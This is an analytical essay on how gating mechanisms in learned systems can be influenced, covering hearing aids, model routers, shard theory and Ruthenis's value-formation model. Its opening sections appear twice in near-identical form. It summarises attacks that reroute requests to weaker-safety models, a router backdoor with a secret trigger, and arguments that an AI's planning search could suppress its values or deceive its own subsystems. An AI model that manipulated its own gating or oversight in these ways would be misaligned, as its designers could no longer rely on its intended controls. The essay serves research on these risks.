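# When a component influences the gate: situation classifiers, routing and internal takeover in learned systems

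## Gates, situation classifiers and internal takeover

Few complicated systems always behave the same way. A robot arm may use one controller to cross the workspace and another to close its gripper on a cup. Many large language models pass each fragment of text through only a few of their sub-networks. People follow one set of habits at work and another on holiday. In each case, something selects which part is in control at that moment, based on an assessment of the circumstances.

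A situation classifier can be wrong, and its output can also be influenced. An outsider can word a request to resemble a different kind. Less obviously, the active component may affect the information the classifier uses, and so affect how long that component stays active. This matters because careful work on a component's behavior is of little use if the component is inactive when it is needed.

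A modern hearing aid is a simple example of a system with a gate. It holds several programs, such as one for conversation in a noisy room and one for music. Each program is a *component*, a part of a system that can steer its behaviour when active. The *situation classifier* is the part that identifies the kind of situation the system is in. In a hearing aid, it is an algorithm that sorts the surrounding sound into a few kinds, such as quiet, speech, noise and music. The *gate* is the mechanism that activates components according to the classifier's output. The *gating signal* is the information the gate uses to select components, which here is the sound at the microphones.

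Cui and Groth (2017), in *How Accurate are Environmental Classifiers in Hearing Aids?*, played recordings to six premium aids for up to 22 hours and compared the aids' logs with the labels that nine listeners gave the same sounds. All six recognised both quiet and plain speech almost perfectly. They did much worse with a conversation in a supermarket with soft background music. Of the four aids with a music category, two logged all of it as music, a third logged 84% and the fourth 37%. Cui and Groth both worked for ReSound, whose own aid scored best, so the ranking deserves some suspicion. If such an aid switches programs according to its classification, the wearer will not get the conversation program in that supermarket, however good that program is.

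In that case the sound was ambiguous, and nobody had tampered with anything. Now suppose an engineer wired the hearing aid's classifier to the aid's output instead of its microphones. The music program lets through sustained tones that the conversation program would suppress. While the music program is on, the classifier therefore receives more music-like sound and tends to keep that program on for longer than the engineer intended. This is *internal takeover*, in which a component gains more control over the whole system than the design gives it by influencing when it or competing components are active. A system that learned its own gate may have no written design to compare with. A claim of takeover then needs another baseline, such as how often the component would be active if the gate used only outside evidence.

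"Situation classifier" is a descriptive phrase, not a standard term. The closest established term is probably "situation detector", which Cosmides and Tooby (2000) posit as part of the human mind in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions*. They treat each emotion as a program that switches other mental programs on and off once a detector recognises a kind of situation, such as being alone at night with a predator possibly near. Machine-learning engineers usually speak of a router or gating network, which does both the sorting and the switching. In software engineering, *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) defines a "decision gate" as the point where a program asks a model to pick one of a few declared options and acts on the answer without human involvement.

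A situation classifier can be a separate component, but it doesn't have to be. *HarmoWAM* (2026), a robot-control system, uses a separate small network to compute a score from features of the current camera image. A score above 0.5 hands control to an expert for precise manipulation, and a lower score hands it to an expert for wider-ranging movement. In shard theory, learned values become active in contexts like those that reinforced them, so the sorting is implicit in what each value responds to.

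### Why systems have gates

The simplest reason is to save computation. *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting model with five small expert networks attached, of which only the two that the router scored highest were run for each input. This took 40% of the computation needed to run all five and kept 63% of the reduction in error.

Gates also allow for specialised skills, as in the robot with its two experts, but the word "expert" can suggest more specialisation than there is. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) reports that texts with unrelated meanings can activate exactly the same experts while the language model gpt-oss processes a prompt.

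Different situations call for different rules, some of which cannot operate together. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of sleeping and fleeing a predator, which require opposite states of the body. If the cues for both could act at once, the two programs would interfere with each other, so something has to override one of them.

### Four sources of influence

An outsider can influence a gate by controlling the input or by supplying weights or some other part. The training process can influence it without anyone intending it. A component or the agent itself can also influence it, through its actions or reasoning, and only this last kind counts as internal takeover in the strict sense. The other cases matter because they reveal weaknesses that a component could also exploit, and because they are much easier to observe.

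An outsider can influence a router through its input, without altering the models it chooses between. Many services now use a router to send each request to one of several language models that differ in price and ability. The router bases its choice on the request, so a customer can word the request to change that choice. *RerouteGuard* (2026) tried three methods of attack on four mainstream routers and changed the choice of model more than 80% of the time on average, often by exploiting how the routers judge a query's complexity. A customer might do this to get an expensive model's answer at a cheap model's price. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes the reverse attack, which sends a request to a cheaper model with weaker safety training.

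An outsider can influence a gate through the model's weights or through a contributed part. *Trigger the Straggler* (2026) examines a threat in which a publisher alters only a model's router before releasing it, and keeps a secret trigger that later steers work onto one machine and overloads it. Every expert in that model is clean, so inspecting only the experts would miss the change. A contributed part can also influence which component is chosen without any change to the weights, as when the developer of a software tool writes the description that an AI agent uses to choose among tools.

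Training can create a self-reinforcing loop without an attacker. An expert that receives more inputs early in training improves sooner, and the router then picks it more often, as *Robust Experts* (2025) explains for image classifiers. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) shows that, in an idealised model, an arbitrarily small early advantage can grow until the router sends everything to one expert.

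Phan and colleagues work out a version in which the favoured expert also changes what the router reads. Take two experts with errors ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and let p be the weight that the router gives to expert 1. Training lowers the combined error pℓ₁ + (1 − p)ℓ₂. The router and both experts read the output of the same shared layers, and training adjusts those layers too. The steps are then:

1. The adjustment to the shared layers lowers ℓ₁ at a rate roughly proportional to p, and ℓ₂ at a rate roughly proportional to 1 − p. If p is above one half, expert 1 improves faster.
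2. Whenever ℓ₁ is below ℓ₂, the update to the router raises p.
3. A higher p bends the shared layers further towards expert 1, and the cycle repeats until p is close to 1.

The derivation drops some cross terms, which is reasonable early in training, when the two experts have similar errors and pull the shared layers in unrelated directions. The full-sized experiments are consistent with the derivation. When half of a forecasting model's layers were trainable, the router went from a partial spread over five experts to a single expert within about 40 steps.

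Phan and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to a normalisation step rather than to the loop. The step removes each input's average and scale, which the router needs to distinguish inputs. A second forecasting model without this normalisation kept its choices spread almost evenly for 400 steps. Their remedy, letting the router read the raw input, restored the spread in all 12 settings they tried. But it both restores the missing information and cuts the loop, so it cannot show how much each contributed. In a more informative control, they put the average and scale back into the shared layers' output and let the router read that, and 11 of 18 settings still collapsed. The information was available again, but the experts' training could still reshape what the router read, so I would not dismiss the loop as a side issue.

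## Gates, situation classifiers and internal takeover

Few complicated systems behave the same way all the time. A robot arm may have one controller for crossing the workspace and another for closing its gripper on a cup. Many large language models pass each fragment of text through only a few of their sub-networks. People follow different habits at work and on holiday. In each case, something selects which part is in control at the moment, based on an assessment of the situation.

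A situation classifier can misread the situation, and its reading can also be influenced. An outsider can word a request so that it resembles a different kind of request. The component currently in control may also affect the information the classifier uses, and so affect how long that component stays in control. This matters because careful work on how a component behaves does little good if the component is off when it is needed.

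A modern hearing aid is a simple example of a system with a gate. It holds several programs, such as one for conversation in a noisy room and one for music. Each program is a *component*, a part of a system that can steer the system's behaviour when active. An algorithm sorts the surrounding sound into kinds such as quiet, speech, noise and music. This algorithm is the aid's *situation classifier*, the part that sorts the present circumstances into kinds. The *gate* is the mechanism that activates components according to the classifier's output. The *gating signal* is the information used to determine which components to activate, in this case the sound at the microphones.

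Cui and Groth (2017), in *How Accurate are Environmental Classifiers in Hearing Aids?*, played recordings to six premium aids for up to 22 hours and compared the aids' logs with the labels that nine listeners gave the same sounds. All six recognised quiet and plain speech almost perfectly, but they did much worse on a supermarket conversation with soft music in the background. Of the four aids with a music category, two logged all of it as music, a third logged 84% and the fourth 37%. Both authors worked for ReSound, whose own aid scored best, so the ranking deserves some suspicion. If an aid classifies this conversation as music and chooses its program accordingly, the wearer will not get the conversation program, however good it is.

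A hearing aid's situation classifier can misjudge ambiguous sound even when no program influences it. But suppose an engineer wired the classifier to the aid's output instead of its microphones. The music program lets through sustained tones that the conversation program would suppress. Once the music program is on, the classifier receives more music-like sound, so the program tends to stay on for longer than the engineer intended. This is an example of *internal takeover*, in which a component gains more control over the whole system than the design gives it by influencing when it or competing components are active. Wiring the classifier to the microphones is a mild form of the protection that computer security requires for a reference monitor, a checking mechanism that the programs under it cannot alter.

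The phrase "than the design gives it" may not apply to a system that learned its own gate, because such a system may have no written design. A claim of takeover then needs another baseline, such as how often the component would be active if the gate used only outside evidence.

"Situation classifier" is a descriptive phrase, not a standard term. The closest established term is probably "situation detector", which Cosmides and Tooby (2000) use in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions* for a mechanism they posit in the human mind. They treat each emotion as a program that switches other mental programs on and off once a detector recognises a kind of situation, such as being alone at night with a predator possibly nearby. Machine-learning engineers usually use the terms "router" or "gating network" for a component that does both the classifying and the switching. In software engineering,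 *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) defines a "decision gate" as the point where a program has a model pick one of a few declared options and acts on the answer with no person in the loop.

The classifier can be a separate component or implicit in other parts of the system. *HarmoWAM* (2026), a robot-control system, uses a separate small network to compute a score from features of the current camera image. If the score is above 0.5, the system gives control to an expert for precise manipulation; otherwise, it gives control to an expert for wider-ranging movement. In shard theory, learned values become active in contexts like those that reinforced them, so the classification is implicit in what each value responds to.

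### Why systems have gates

The simplest reason to use a gate is to save computation. In *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) attached five small expert networks to a forecasting model and ran only the two that the router scored highest for each input. This used 40% of the computation of running all five and achieved 63% of the error reduction.

Gates also allow for specialised skills, as in the robot with two experts, though the word "expert" can overstate how specialised a component is. According to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), texts with unrelated meanings can activate exactly the same experts while the language model gpt-oss processes a prompt.

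Different settings call for different rules, some of which cannot operate together. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of sleep and flight from a predator, which need opposite states of the body. If the cues for both could act at once, the two programs would interfere with each other, so something has to override one of them.

### Four sources of influence

An outsider can influence a gate by controlling the input or by supplying weights or some other part. The training process can also influence it without anyone intending this, and so can a component or the agent itself, through its actions or reasoning. Only influence from a component or the agent counts as internal takeover in the strict sense. The other cases matter because they reveal weaknesses that a component could also exploit, and because they are much easier to observe.

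Controlling a gate's input is often enough to influence its choice. Many services now use a router to send each request to one of several language models that differ in price and ability. The router has to read the request, which the customer writes. *RerouteGuard* (2026) tried three attack methods on four mainstream routers, with an average success rate above 80%, often by exploiting how the routers judge a query's complexity. A customer might do this to get an expensive model's answer at a cheaper model's price. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes the reverse attack, in which an attacker alters neither model but gets a request sent to a cheaper one with weaker safety training.

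An outsider who supplies the weights can tamper with the gate in advance. *Trigger the Straggler* (2026) examines a publisher who changes only a model's router before releasing it, and who keeps a secret trigger that later steers work onto one machine and overloads it. The experts are unaltered, so inspecting them alone would find nothing. A contributed part can also influence the gate without changing any weights. For example, the developer of a software tool may also write the description that an AI agent uses to choose among tools.

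Training can bias a gate even without an attacker. *Robust Experts* (2025) explains that in image classifiers, an expert that receives more inputs early on improves sooner, so the router picks it more often. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) shows that, in an idealised model, an arbitrarily small early advantage can grow until the router sends every input to one expert.

Phan and colleagues work out a version in which the favoured expert also changes what the router reads. Take two experts with errors ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and let p be the weight that the router gives to expert 1. Training lowers the combined error pℓ₁ + (1 − p)ℓ₂. The router and both experts read the output of the same shared layers, and training adjusts those layers too. The loop then runs as follows:

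1. The adjustment to the shared layers lowers ℓ₁ at a rate roughly proportional to p, and ℓ₂ at a rate roughly proportional to 1 − p. If p is above one half, expert 1 improves faster.
2. Whenever ℓ₁ is below ℓ₂, the update to the router raises p.
3. A higher p bends the shared layers further towards expert 1, and the cycle repeats until p is close to 1.

The derivation drops some cross terms, which is reasonable early in training, when the two experts have similar errors and pull the shared layers in unrelated directions. The full-sized experiments are consistent with the derivation. When half of a forecasting model's layers were trainable, the router went from a partial spread over five experts to a single expert within about 40 steps.

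Phan and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to a normalisation step rather than to the loop. The step strips out each input's average and scale, which the router needs to tell inputs apart. A second forecasting model without that step kept its choices spread almost evenly for 400 steps. Their remedy is to let the router read the raw input, and when they made that one change to a standard router, the spread recovered in all 12 settings they tried. The remedy restores the missing information and cuts the loop at the same time, so its success doesn't establish how much each contributed. In a control, they added the average and scale back to the shared layers' output and let the router read that. The router still collapsed in 11 of 18 settings, which suggests that missing information was not the only cause.

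*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes a slower feedback loop that can arise when a deployed router's past decisions become its training data. If the router has always sent some type of query to a model that handles it badly, the next version has few examples of other models handling it well, which reinforces the original misjudgement.

The agent and its components can also influence the gate, because what the agent does changes its situation. Biedenkapp (2026), writing on reinforcement learning, separates context that the environment imposes from context that the agent drives. HarmoWAM's gate takes camera images as input, and the active expert moves the arm that appears in them. This influence is mostly appropriate, since the gate should switch to the precise expert once the arm has reached the cup. It would be takeover if one expert's movements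 kept the gate selecting that expert for longer than the task warranted. Reasoning can have the same effect as action. For example, someone who decides that tonight is a special occasion changes how they classify the situation without changing anything in the room.

Cosmides and Tooby describe components that affect their own detectors. Once the fear of being stalked is active, a person needs less evidence to respond as if there were a threat. The more intense someone's jealousy, the less evidence they need to believe in an infidelity. On this account, needing less evidence when afraid is good design, at least for the conditions in which it evolved, because overlooking a predator is far more harmful than a false alarm. Ordinary fear that sustains itself is therefore not takeover, but morbid jealousy, in which people may hallucinate the evidence, looks much more like it.

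*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents a more calculating version, as a theoretical argument rather than an observation. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent with one subsystem that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may try to fool the first. They concede that treating the two as separate agents with their own goals is not particularly realistic, but they still worry because no designer can specify every part of a complex system by hand, and a search through many possible solutions may turn up parts with aims that nobody chose.

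### Feedback without intention

A component can gain control of a gate without having a goal. Suppose component B is active whenever x + b·a is above 0. The evidence about the situation, x, is drawn independently at each step from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so it usually counts against B. The value of a is 1 if B was active on the previous step and 0 otherwise, and b is the amount that this previous activity adds to the sum.

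If B is inactive, it becomes active only when x is above 0, which is more than one standard deviation above the mean. The chance of that is 15.9%, whatever the value of b. If B is active, it becomes inactive only when x is at or below −b. With b = 2, that is at least one standard deviation below the mean, and the chance is again 15.9%. With b = 3, it is at least two standard deviations below the mean, and the chance is 2.3%.

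In the long run B must enter the active state as often as it leaves. Writing s for the share of steps on which B is active, this means (1 − s) × (chance of entering) = s × (chance of leaving), and so

s = (chance of entering) / (chance of entering + chance of leaving).

For b = 3 that is 0.159 / (0.159 + 0.023), or about 0.87.

| Head start b | Chance of entering | Chance of leaving | Share of time active | Average active spell |
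|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 16% | 1.2 steps |
| 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 24% | 2 steps |
| 2 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 50% | 6.3 steps |
| 3 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 87% | 44 steps |

The evidence is the same in every row. With b = 3, B is active on more than 70% of all steps despite fresh evidence against it. Feedback into the gate is enough to cause this, even though B has no model of the gate and no plan to keep control of it.

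A head start can be useful because real situations persist. If a predator was nearby a moment ago, one probably still is, so a good gate should give some weight to its previous reading. In the example, though, the evidence at each step is independent of the evidence at the next, so the head start carries no information.

The share of time B is active does not alone show whether the gate has feedback. A gate without feedback would also keep B active about 87% of the time if the evidence averaged +1.15. Econometricians face the same problem, which they call separating true from spurious state dependence, when they ask whether being poor this year causes poverty next year or whether the same people simply stay at risk. An engineer can tell the two gates apart by switching B off for one step, a test that economists usually cannot run. Without feedback, the chance that B is active on the next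 step is still 87%. With b = 3, it falls from 98% to 16%, and B takes about six steps on average to return.

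## Values that switch on by context: shard theory

Component B in the worked example stayed active without any model of its gate. People can influence their own situation more deliberately. For instance, someone who eats too many sweets may plan a supermarket route that avoids them. Shard theory, which tries to explain how learned values form, implies that some values can affect when others become active.

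Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), set out shard theory on the AI Alignment Forum in September 2022. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises their central idea that human values are influences on decisions, created by reinforcement, that become active in particular contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. Many AI systems also learn by reinforcement, so the same account might apply to them.

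### How a shard forms

Pope and Turner use the example of a baby who likes juice. Their account runs roughly as follows:

1. The baby gets some juice, perhaps by accident, and its sweetness activates reward circuitry that is present from birth.
2. This circuitry strengthens the computations that led to the juice, though it can't identify them precisely. David Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, suggests that it might strengthen whatever was running during the last 30 seconds but not just before.
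3. The strengthened computations are now more likely to run when the baby's brain receives similar inputs, so the sight of a juice pouch prompts the baby to grab it.
4. As grabbing leads to more juice, reinforcement also strengthens earlier steps, such as moving around to find the pouch and working out where it might be.

The resulting group of computations is the juice-shard. Udell's crude rule would also strengthen movements unrelated to the juice, but he expects these to end up as something like tics because they don't reliably lead to reward. The same process can build values that aren't about food. In CHAI's example, a friend's smile activates the reward circuitry, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

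Once a child can plan, several shards may be active at the same time and favour different plans. Pope and Turner describe active shards as "bidding" for plans. A bid is a learned effect on planning, and a shard can make one without understanding planning. The juice-shard influences planning in whatever ways have led to juice before, which might include bringing a memory of juice to mind.

Pope and Turner define a shard's context as the inputs its circuit receives, rather than the person's surroundings. A pouch of juice in a closed cupboard may therefore have no effect on the juice-shard, while vividly imagining juice during a bus ride may activate it. In this report's terms, each shard has its own implicit situation classifier, and much of its gating signal comes from other parts of the same brain. Anything that changes those inputs, including a shift of attention, can switch the shard on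 or off.

How far such a change spreads depends on whether shards share the circuits that detect features of the world. Udell notes that they can share these circuits or have their own. Altering a shared detector affects several shards at once.

### Avoiding the sweets aisle

In Pope and Turner's supermarket example, shards that can influence planning steer the shopper away from the sweets aisle, so the sweet-shard never fully activates. This works because she plans her route before the sweet-shard becomes strong. Suppose her concern for health has a strength of 5 everywhere, while the pull of sweets has a strength of 1 at home and 8 in front of the shelf. Sweets would outweigh health in the aisle, but she plans her route at home, where health is stronger, and the route determines whether she enters the aisle at all.

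This is manipulation of a gate. A suitable baseline is how often the sweet-shard would be active if she chose her route only for convenience. Compared with that baseline, her concern for health has gained control by keeping a competitor inactive. Most people would call this self-control and approve of it, probably because they identify with the side that wins. But the mechanism itself is neutral, and a drinker who finds a reason to walk home past the bar is using it too.

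Udell applies the theory to people who alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. A coalition of shards keeps the alcoholic shard inactive by steering the person away from anything associated with alcohol, but once the person encounters such a cue, the alcoholic shard takes over. Hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to value a reward much more when it is very close, would predict a similar pattern, so the pattern alone is weak evidence for shards.

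Controlling the context can also change how strong each shard becomes. Udell imagines someone who dislikes their own egotism and turns down the most prestigious law school that accepted them, even though the money would serve their other goals. They expect that life there would keep rewarding the egotism until it dominated. Similarly, he says, most people avoid heroin, despite knowing how strongly it would activate their reward circuitry, because their other values would count for little afterwards.

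A shard can lose influence without becoming weaker. For example, suppose that when two shards are active, the chance of following each one is proportional to eˢ, where s is the shard's strength. Both start at s = 0, so each has a 50% chance. Suppose the shopper then keeps avoiding the aisle, so only the health-shard is reinforced, and each reinforcement adds 0.1 to its strength. After 30 reinforcements, the chance of following the health-shard is e³ / (e³ + 1), or about 95%. The sweet-shard's strength is still 0, but the chance of following it has fallen to about 5%.

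In people, cravings often override plans. *Shard theory is it true for humans* (2024), which compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, points out that nobody would need to diet if a plan to be healthy always overcame the desire for sweets. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning. But it also finds that the theory leaves out top-down control, in which a person's goals direct their attention regardless of their surroundings.

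The same essay describes experiments that suggest how a craving might influence its own gate without planning. Anderson and colleagues asked people to find circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. Colours that had earned money before kept capturing attention, and the effect was larger in people who released more dopamine. If sweets work the same way, past rewards make a shopper more likely to notice them, and noticing them helps activate the craving.

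### Ruthenis's model: heuristics and a general-purpose search

In *Value Formation*, Thane Ruthenis (2022) models more explicitly how such influences interact with planning. The model starts with an agent that has a world-model and many simple heuristics. Each heuristic takes part of the world-model as input and recommends actions. It activates more strongly the further the thing it controls is from its target.

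Heuristics can conflict, so Ruthenis supposes that training gives them a shared channel. Each heuristic puts its activation strength into the channel, and some function of all the strengths determines which heuristics act. The strengths can have different ranges. If one heuristic's strength ranges from 0 to 10 and another's from 30 to 500, the second overrides the first whenever they conflict.

This channel is a gate whose signal comes from the components competing for control. A hearing aid's classifier uses sound from the room, whereas a heuristic here could gain control by sending a higher number, even with no change in the world. Training should limit this by weakening a heuristic that often acts at the wrong time and lowers the reward.

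In a complicated environment fixed heuristics are not enough, so training also produces a general-purpose search. The search takes the world-model and a problem, in the form of some variables and their desired values, and finds actions that bring the variables as close as possible to those values. It has no goal of its own at first. Ruthenis argues that the easiest way for training to make it useful is to let the heuristics control it, which they can do in three ways:

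- Input tampering changes the problem that the search receives. A person in severe pain may be able to think only about how to stop it.
- Process tampering biases the search while it runs. A person who is afraid of something may never consider plans that involve it.
- Output tampering overrides the result. A person staggers back from a sudden threat, whatever they had decided to do.

Ruthenis uses "tampering" to describe ordinary effects of emotions and instincts. Input tampering in this sense differs from reward-input tampering, in which an agent changes the input to its reward function.

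Process tampering deserves the most attention, because when a plan never comes to mind, the person has nothing to question. Suppose two heuristics, one for rest and one for company, affect how someone chooses to spend an evening. The invented numbers below are the activation strengths that would remain after each plan. The search picks the plan with the lowest total, as Ruthenis expects it to do when goals conflict.

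| Plan | Rest | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Visit a friend for an hour | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Go to a party | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The search chooses the short visit. Now suppose the rest heuristic can also stop the search from considering any plan that involves going out. Staying at home is the only plan left, so the search picks it, even though it has the worst total. This plan achieves everything the rest heuristic was formed to achieve, although that heuristic's highest strength in the table is lower than the company heuristic's.

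### How reflection could change who is in control

The advantage grows when the agent reflects on its values. In a process that Ruthenis calls value compilation, the search uses the heuristics as evidence of the agent's purpose. It tracks when they activate, simulates situations to test how they would respond, and infers a goal for each. It then looks for a more general goal that several of them serve.

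Ruthenis gives the example of a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection, he concludes that he values high status. He will now happily trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a child. Once the search has a general goal, it no longer preserves the particular ones. If it finds no common goal, it weighs the original goals by their activation strengths.

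The order in which reactions become active affects which values an agent adopts. Suppose someone enjoys looking at spiders and reading about them, but is frightened when one is nearby. In a country with few spiders, the fear rarely activates, and the person concludes that they like spiders. If they later move somewhere with many spiders, the fear has to compete with an established value. If all three reactions had been active equally often from the start, the person might have concluded something closer to "spiders are interesting but they frighten me". A component that keeps a competitor inactive may therefore also reduce the competitor's influence on the values the agent later adopts.

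Some heuristics can interfere with value compilation. A spiritual person may refuse to consider any view of the world without spirits. Someone may reject in advance any line of thought that ends with hating their friends, or may decide to stop generalising at some point and keep a few fixed rules. Ruthenis concludes that such heuristics have an "asymmetric advantage" over others, because they supply evidence about what the agent values and also affect how the search treats that evidence. A heuristic for folding blankets only supplies a little evidence.

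The search could still end up in control of all the heuristics. As the search proves useful, training gives it more capacity and lets it set the problems it will work on later. The heuristics had controlled it mainly by setting those problems themselves. Ruthenis gives several reasons to expect the search to settle on a single goal, or at least a short list. An agent that keeps switching between conflicting goals undoes its own work. Checking a long list of context-specific goals is slow, and such a list gives no guidance in an unfamiliar place. A single abstract goal avoids these problems, and the heuristics then become sources of information that the search can overrule. In one of Ruthenis's examples, a rustle in the grass triggers alarm, but a person who knows that the forest has no predators ignores it.

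Ruthenis finds this worrying for AI systems. Some shard theorists hope that if training gives an AI at least one strong shard that values humans, that shard will ensure the AI treats us well when it works out its values. Ruthenis replies that the AI might decide it valued humanity only as an instance of something more abstract, and replace us with a better instance, as the vain man replaced his cars.

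In Ruthenis's account, the search can gain control in two ways. Training can transfer control to it because that increases reward, or the search's own reasoning can lead it to suppress the heuristics. Only the second would be internal takeover in the strict sense, because in the first the cause is training.

### Do shards really compete like this?

The weakest step is where heuristics lose control to the search. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay sees no reason why this would happen, and thinks the search probably develops from heuristics controlling shared planning machinery, in which case generalised shards would be driving it all along. The commenter also doubts that activation strength always rises with distance from a target, and therefore that a search would try to minimise total activation strength.

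In reply, Ruthenis accepts that a group of shards would not choose value compilation, but argues that training would instil it anyway because agents that generalise their goals cope better with new environments. This is plausible, but the conclusion now depends on how training works in practice, and Ruthenis supports the claim with an argument rather than an experiment.

Another commenter asks why a search that already serves one goal would let value compilation replace that goal. Ruthenis answers that most uses of the search solve only the immediate problem. For example, someone trying to escape certain death is not also defending their instincts against moral philosophy. Other parts may protect existing values instead. A concern for health might favour removing a taste for crisps, while a more general wish to enjoy things favours keeping it.

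Pope and Turner say that most shards are not full subagents. By default, a shard has no planning system of its own and has only the effects that reinforcement has strengthened. Udell goes further and describes large shards as negotiating with one another, but some readers of the theory doubt that this happens in the brain. Udell also writes that the programme as a whole is "probably not going to pan out".

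Others object that the sound parts of shard theory restate older work. One reader noted that it closely resembles an account of decision-making in the lamprey, an eel-like fish. Regions of the lamprey's brain each specialise in one behaviour, such as fleeing or tracking prey, and send a bid whose strength depends on the animal's surroundings and internal state. Another structure suppresses every behaviour except the one with the strongest bid. The resemblance weakens the claim to originality but, if anything, makes the basic picture of competing bids more credible. It does not support the idea that one bidder plans to keep another inactive.

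### What a shard must represent to steer the context

Udell observes that a shard can respond only to things the network can detect. Steering the context requires more than detection. To avoid the sweets aisle deliberately, the shopper's brain must represent the aisle, predict that seeing the sweets will lead her to buy them, and connect that purchase with harm to her health. Her concern for health must also be active early enough to affect the route. The sweet-shard is at a disadvantage because it is barely active when she makes the plan.

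A simpler process could produce the same behaviour. If she has often regretted buying sweets, reinforcement may have taught her to dislike the aisle without her predicting her own desires. To tell the two apart, the shop could swap the sweets with the tinned soup and tell her. If she is planning, she will avoid the sweets' new location and walk down the old aisle freely, but if she has only learned a dislike, she will probably keep avoiding the old aisle for a while.

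Ruthenis suggests that in people, a heuristic can learn to recognise new situations in which it must interfere with the search to survive. If an AI system's weights are frozen after training, its heuristics can't learn this, though its search can still reason. On this view, a narrow heuristic is less likely to take over deliberately in a frozen network than in a person, but the search could still take over.

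### Networks with several context-dependent goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence for shards in an artificial network. It studies a 3.5-million-parameter network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

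Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be equally accurate. A statistical model that used only three distances, such as that between the cheese and the point where the routes separate, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. It made more than a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese", which is good evidence that the choice depends on the situation, though much of the variation remains unexplained.

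Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even after they took walking distance into account. A network that efficiently pursued a single goal and avoided long walks would also prefer nearby cheese, but straight-line distance shouldn't affect its choice, since walls can turn a short gap into a long walk. The finding suggests that seeing cheese close by activates the pursuit of cheese, much as shard theory would predict.

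They also found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. Across 200 mazes, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from other mazes. The network's most likely move at the decision point changed 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often drew the network towards the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself steered the network more effectively, so the 11 channels are probably not the only circuits that track it.

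Another of their interventions is the closest match to the sweets aisle example. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activity while it was choosing where to go. The network became much less likely to go for the cheese, often acting as if it couldn't see it. The circuits for pursuing cheese were still there but no longer received their input. Adding the difference instead had no effect, perhaps because visible cheese already activates those circuits about as much as it can. A similar intervention made the network more likely to head for the corner, and the two interventions could be combined without interfering with each other, which suggests that the two goals are at least partly separate.

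In all these experiments, the researchers changed the gating signal, rather than any part of the network. But the network does affect its own inputs by moving. If it moves toward the corner and away from the cheese, the cheese should have even less influence on its next choice. This feedback would be accidental, as with component B.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) later looked for a goal-directed reasoning process inside a small reinforcement-learning agent and tried to redirect it toward new goals. It found only reflexes tied to particular goals, some of which it could partly redirect. *Searching for Goals*, another account of the same study, concludes that the agent has no long-range reasoning that could be redirected this way. An agent with only reflexes might still learn to avoid a place, but it could not plan to keep one of its own goals inactive.

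Language models reason at much greater length, and their values also respond to context. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that changing a prompt's wording quickly shifts the values a model expresses towards cues in the prompt. It also treats step-by-step reasoning as a separate influence on those values, rejecting the common assumption that reasoning only amplifies the initial response. A language model reads its earlier reasoning as input to each later step, so in Pope and Turner's sense it writes part of its own context. In principle, one learned value could keep another inactive by shaping that reasoning, much as the shopper does by planning at home. A shift in expressed values doesn't establish that this is happening, because a single set of values that is sensitive to wording would also produce a shift.

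## Personal rules and the search for exceptions

A person can plan a route around the sweets aisle, but not every temptation can be avoided. Someone already standing in front of the shelf needs another method, and many people use a rule such as "no sweets on weekdays". Nobody else enforces the rule, so the person who made it can break it at any moment or, more easily, decide that it doesn't apply today.

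George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, built a theory of the will around this problem. Ainslie (1999) treats the mind as a population of processes that survive by obtaining reward. An *interest* is the set of processes that one kind of reward has selected, so it resembles a shard. Ainslie calls two interests separate only when one would undo the other's work. A person may have an ice cream interest and a diet interest, but not a chocolate interest and a vanilla interest, because someone who prefers chocolate now gains nothing by preventing a later switch to vanilla. Different interests dominate at different times, and Ainslie describes the will as a bargain between them.

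### Why preferences reverse

The theory depends on how people value delayed rewards. In hyperbolic discounting, the present value V of a reward is

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Take k = 1 per day, and a choice between 60 now and 100 a day later. The 60 is worth 60 and the 100 is worth 100/2 = 50, so the smaller reward wins. Two days earlier, the values were 60/3 = 20 and 100/4 = 25, and the larger reward was ahead. The preference reverses half a day before the smaller reward becomes available.

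Exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics, produces no reversal. If each day of delay halves a reward's value, the 60 is worth 60 and the 100 is worth 50 on the day the 60 is available. Two days before, they are worth 15 and 12.5, and the ratio between them stays the same however far ahead the choice is made.

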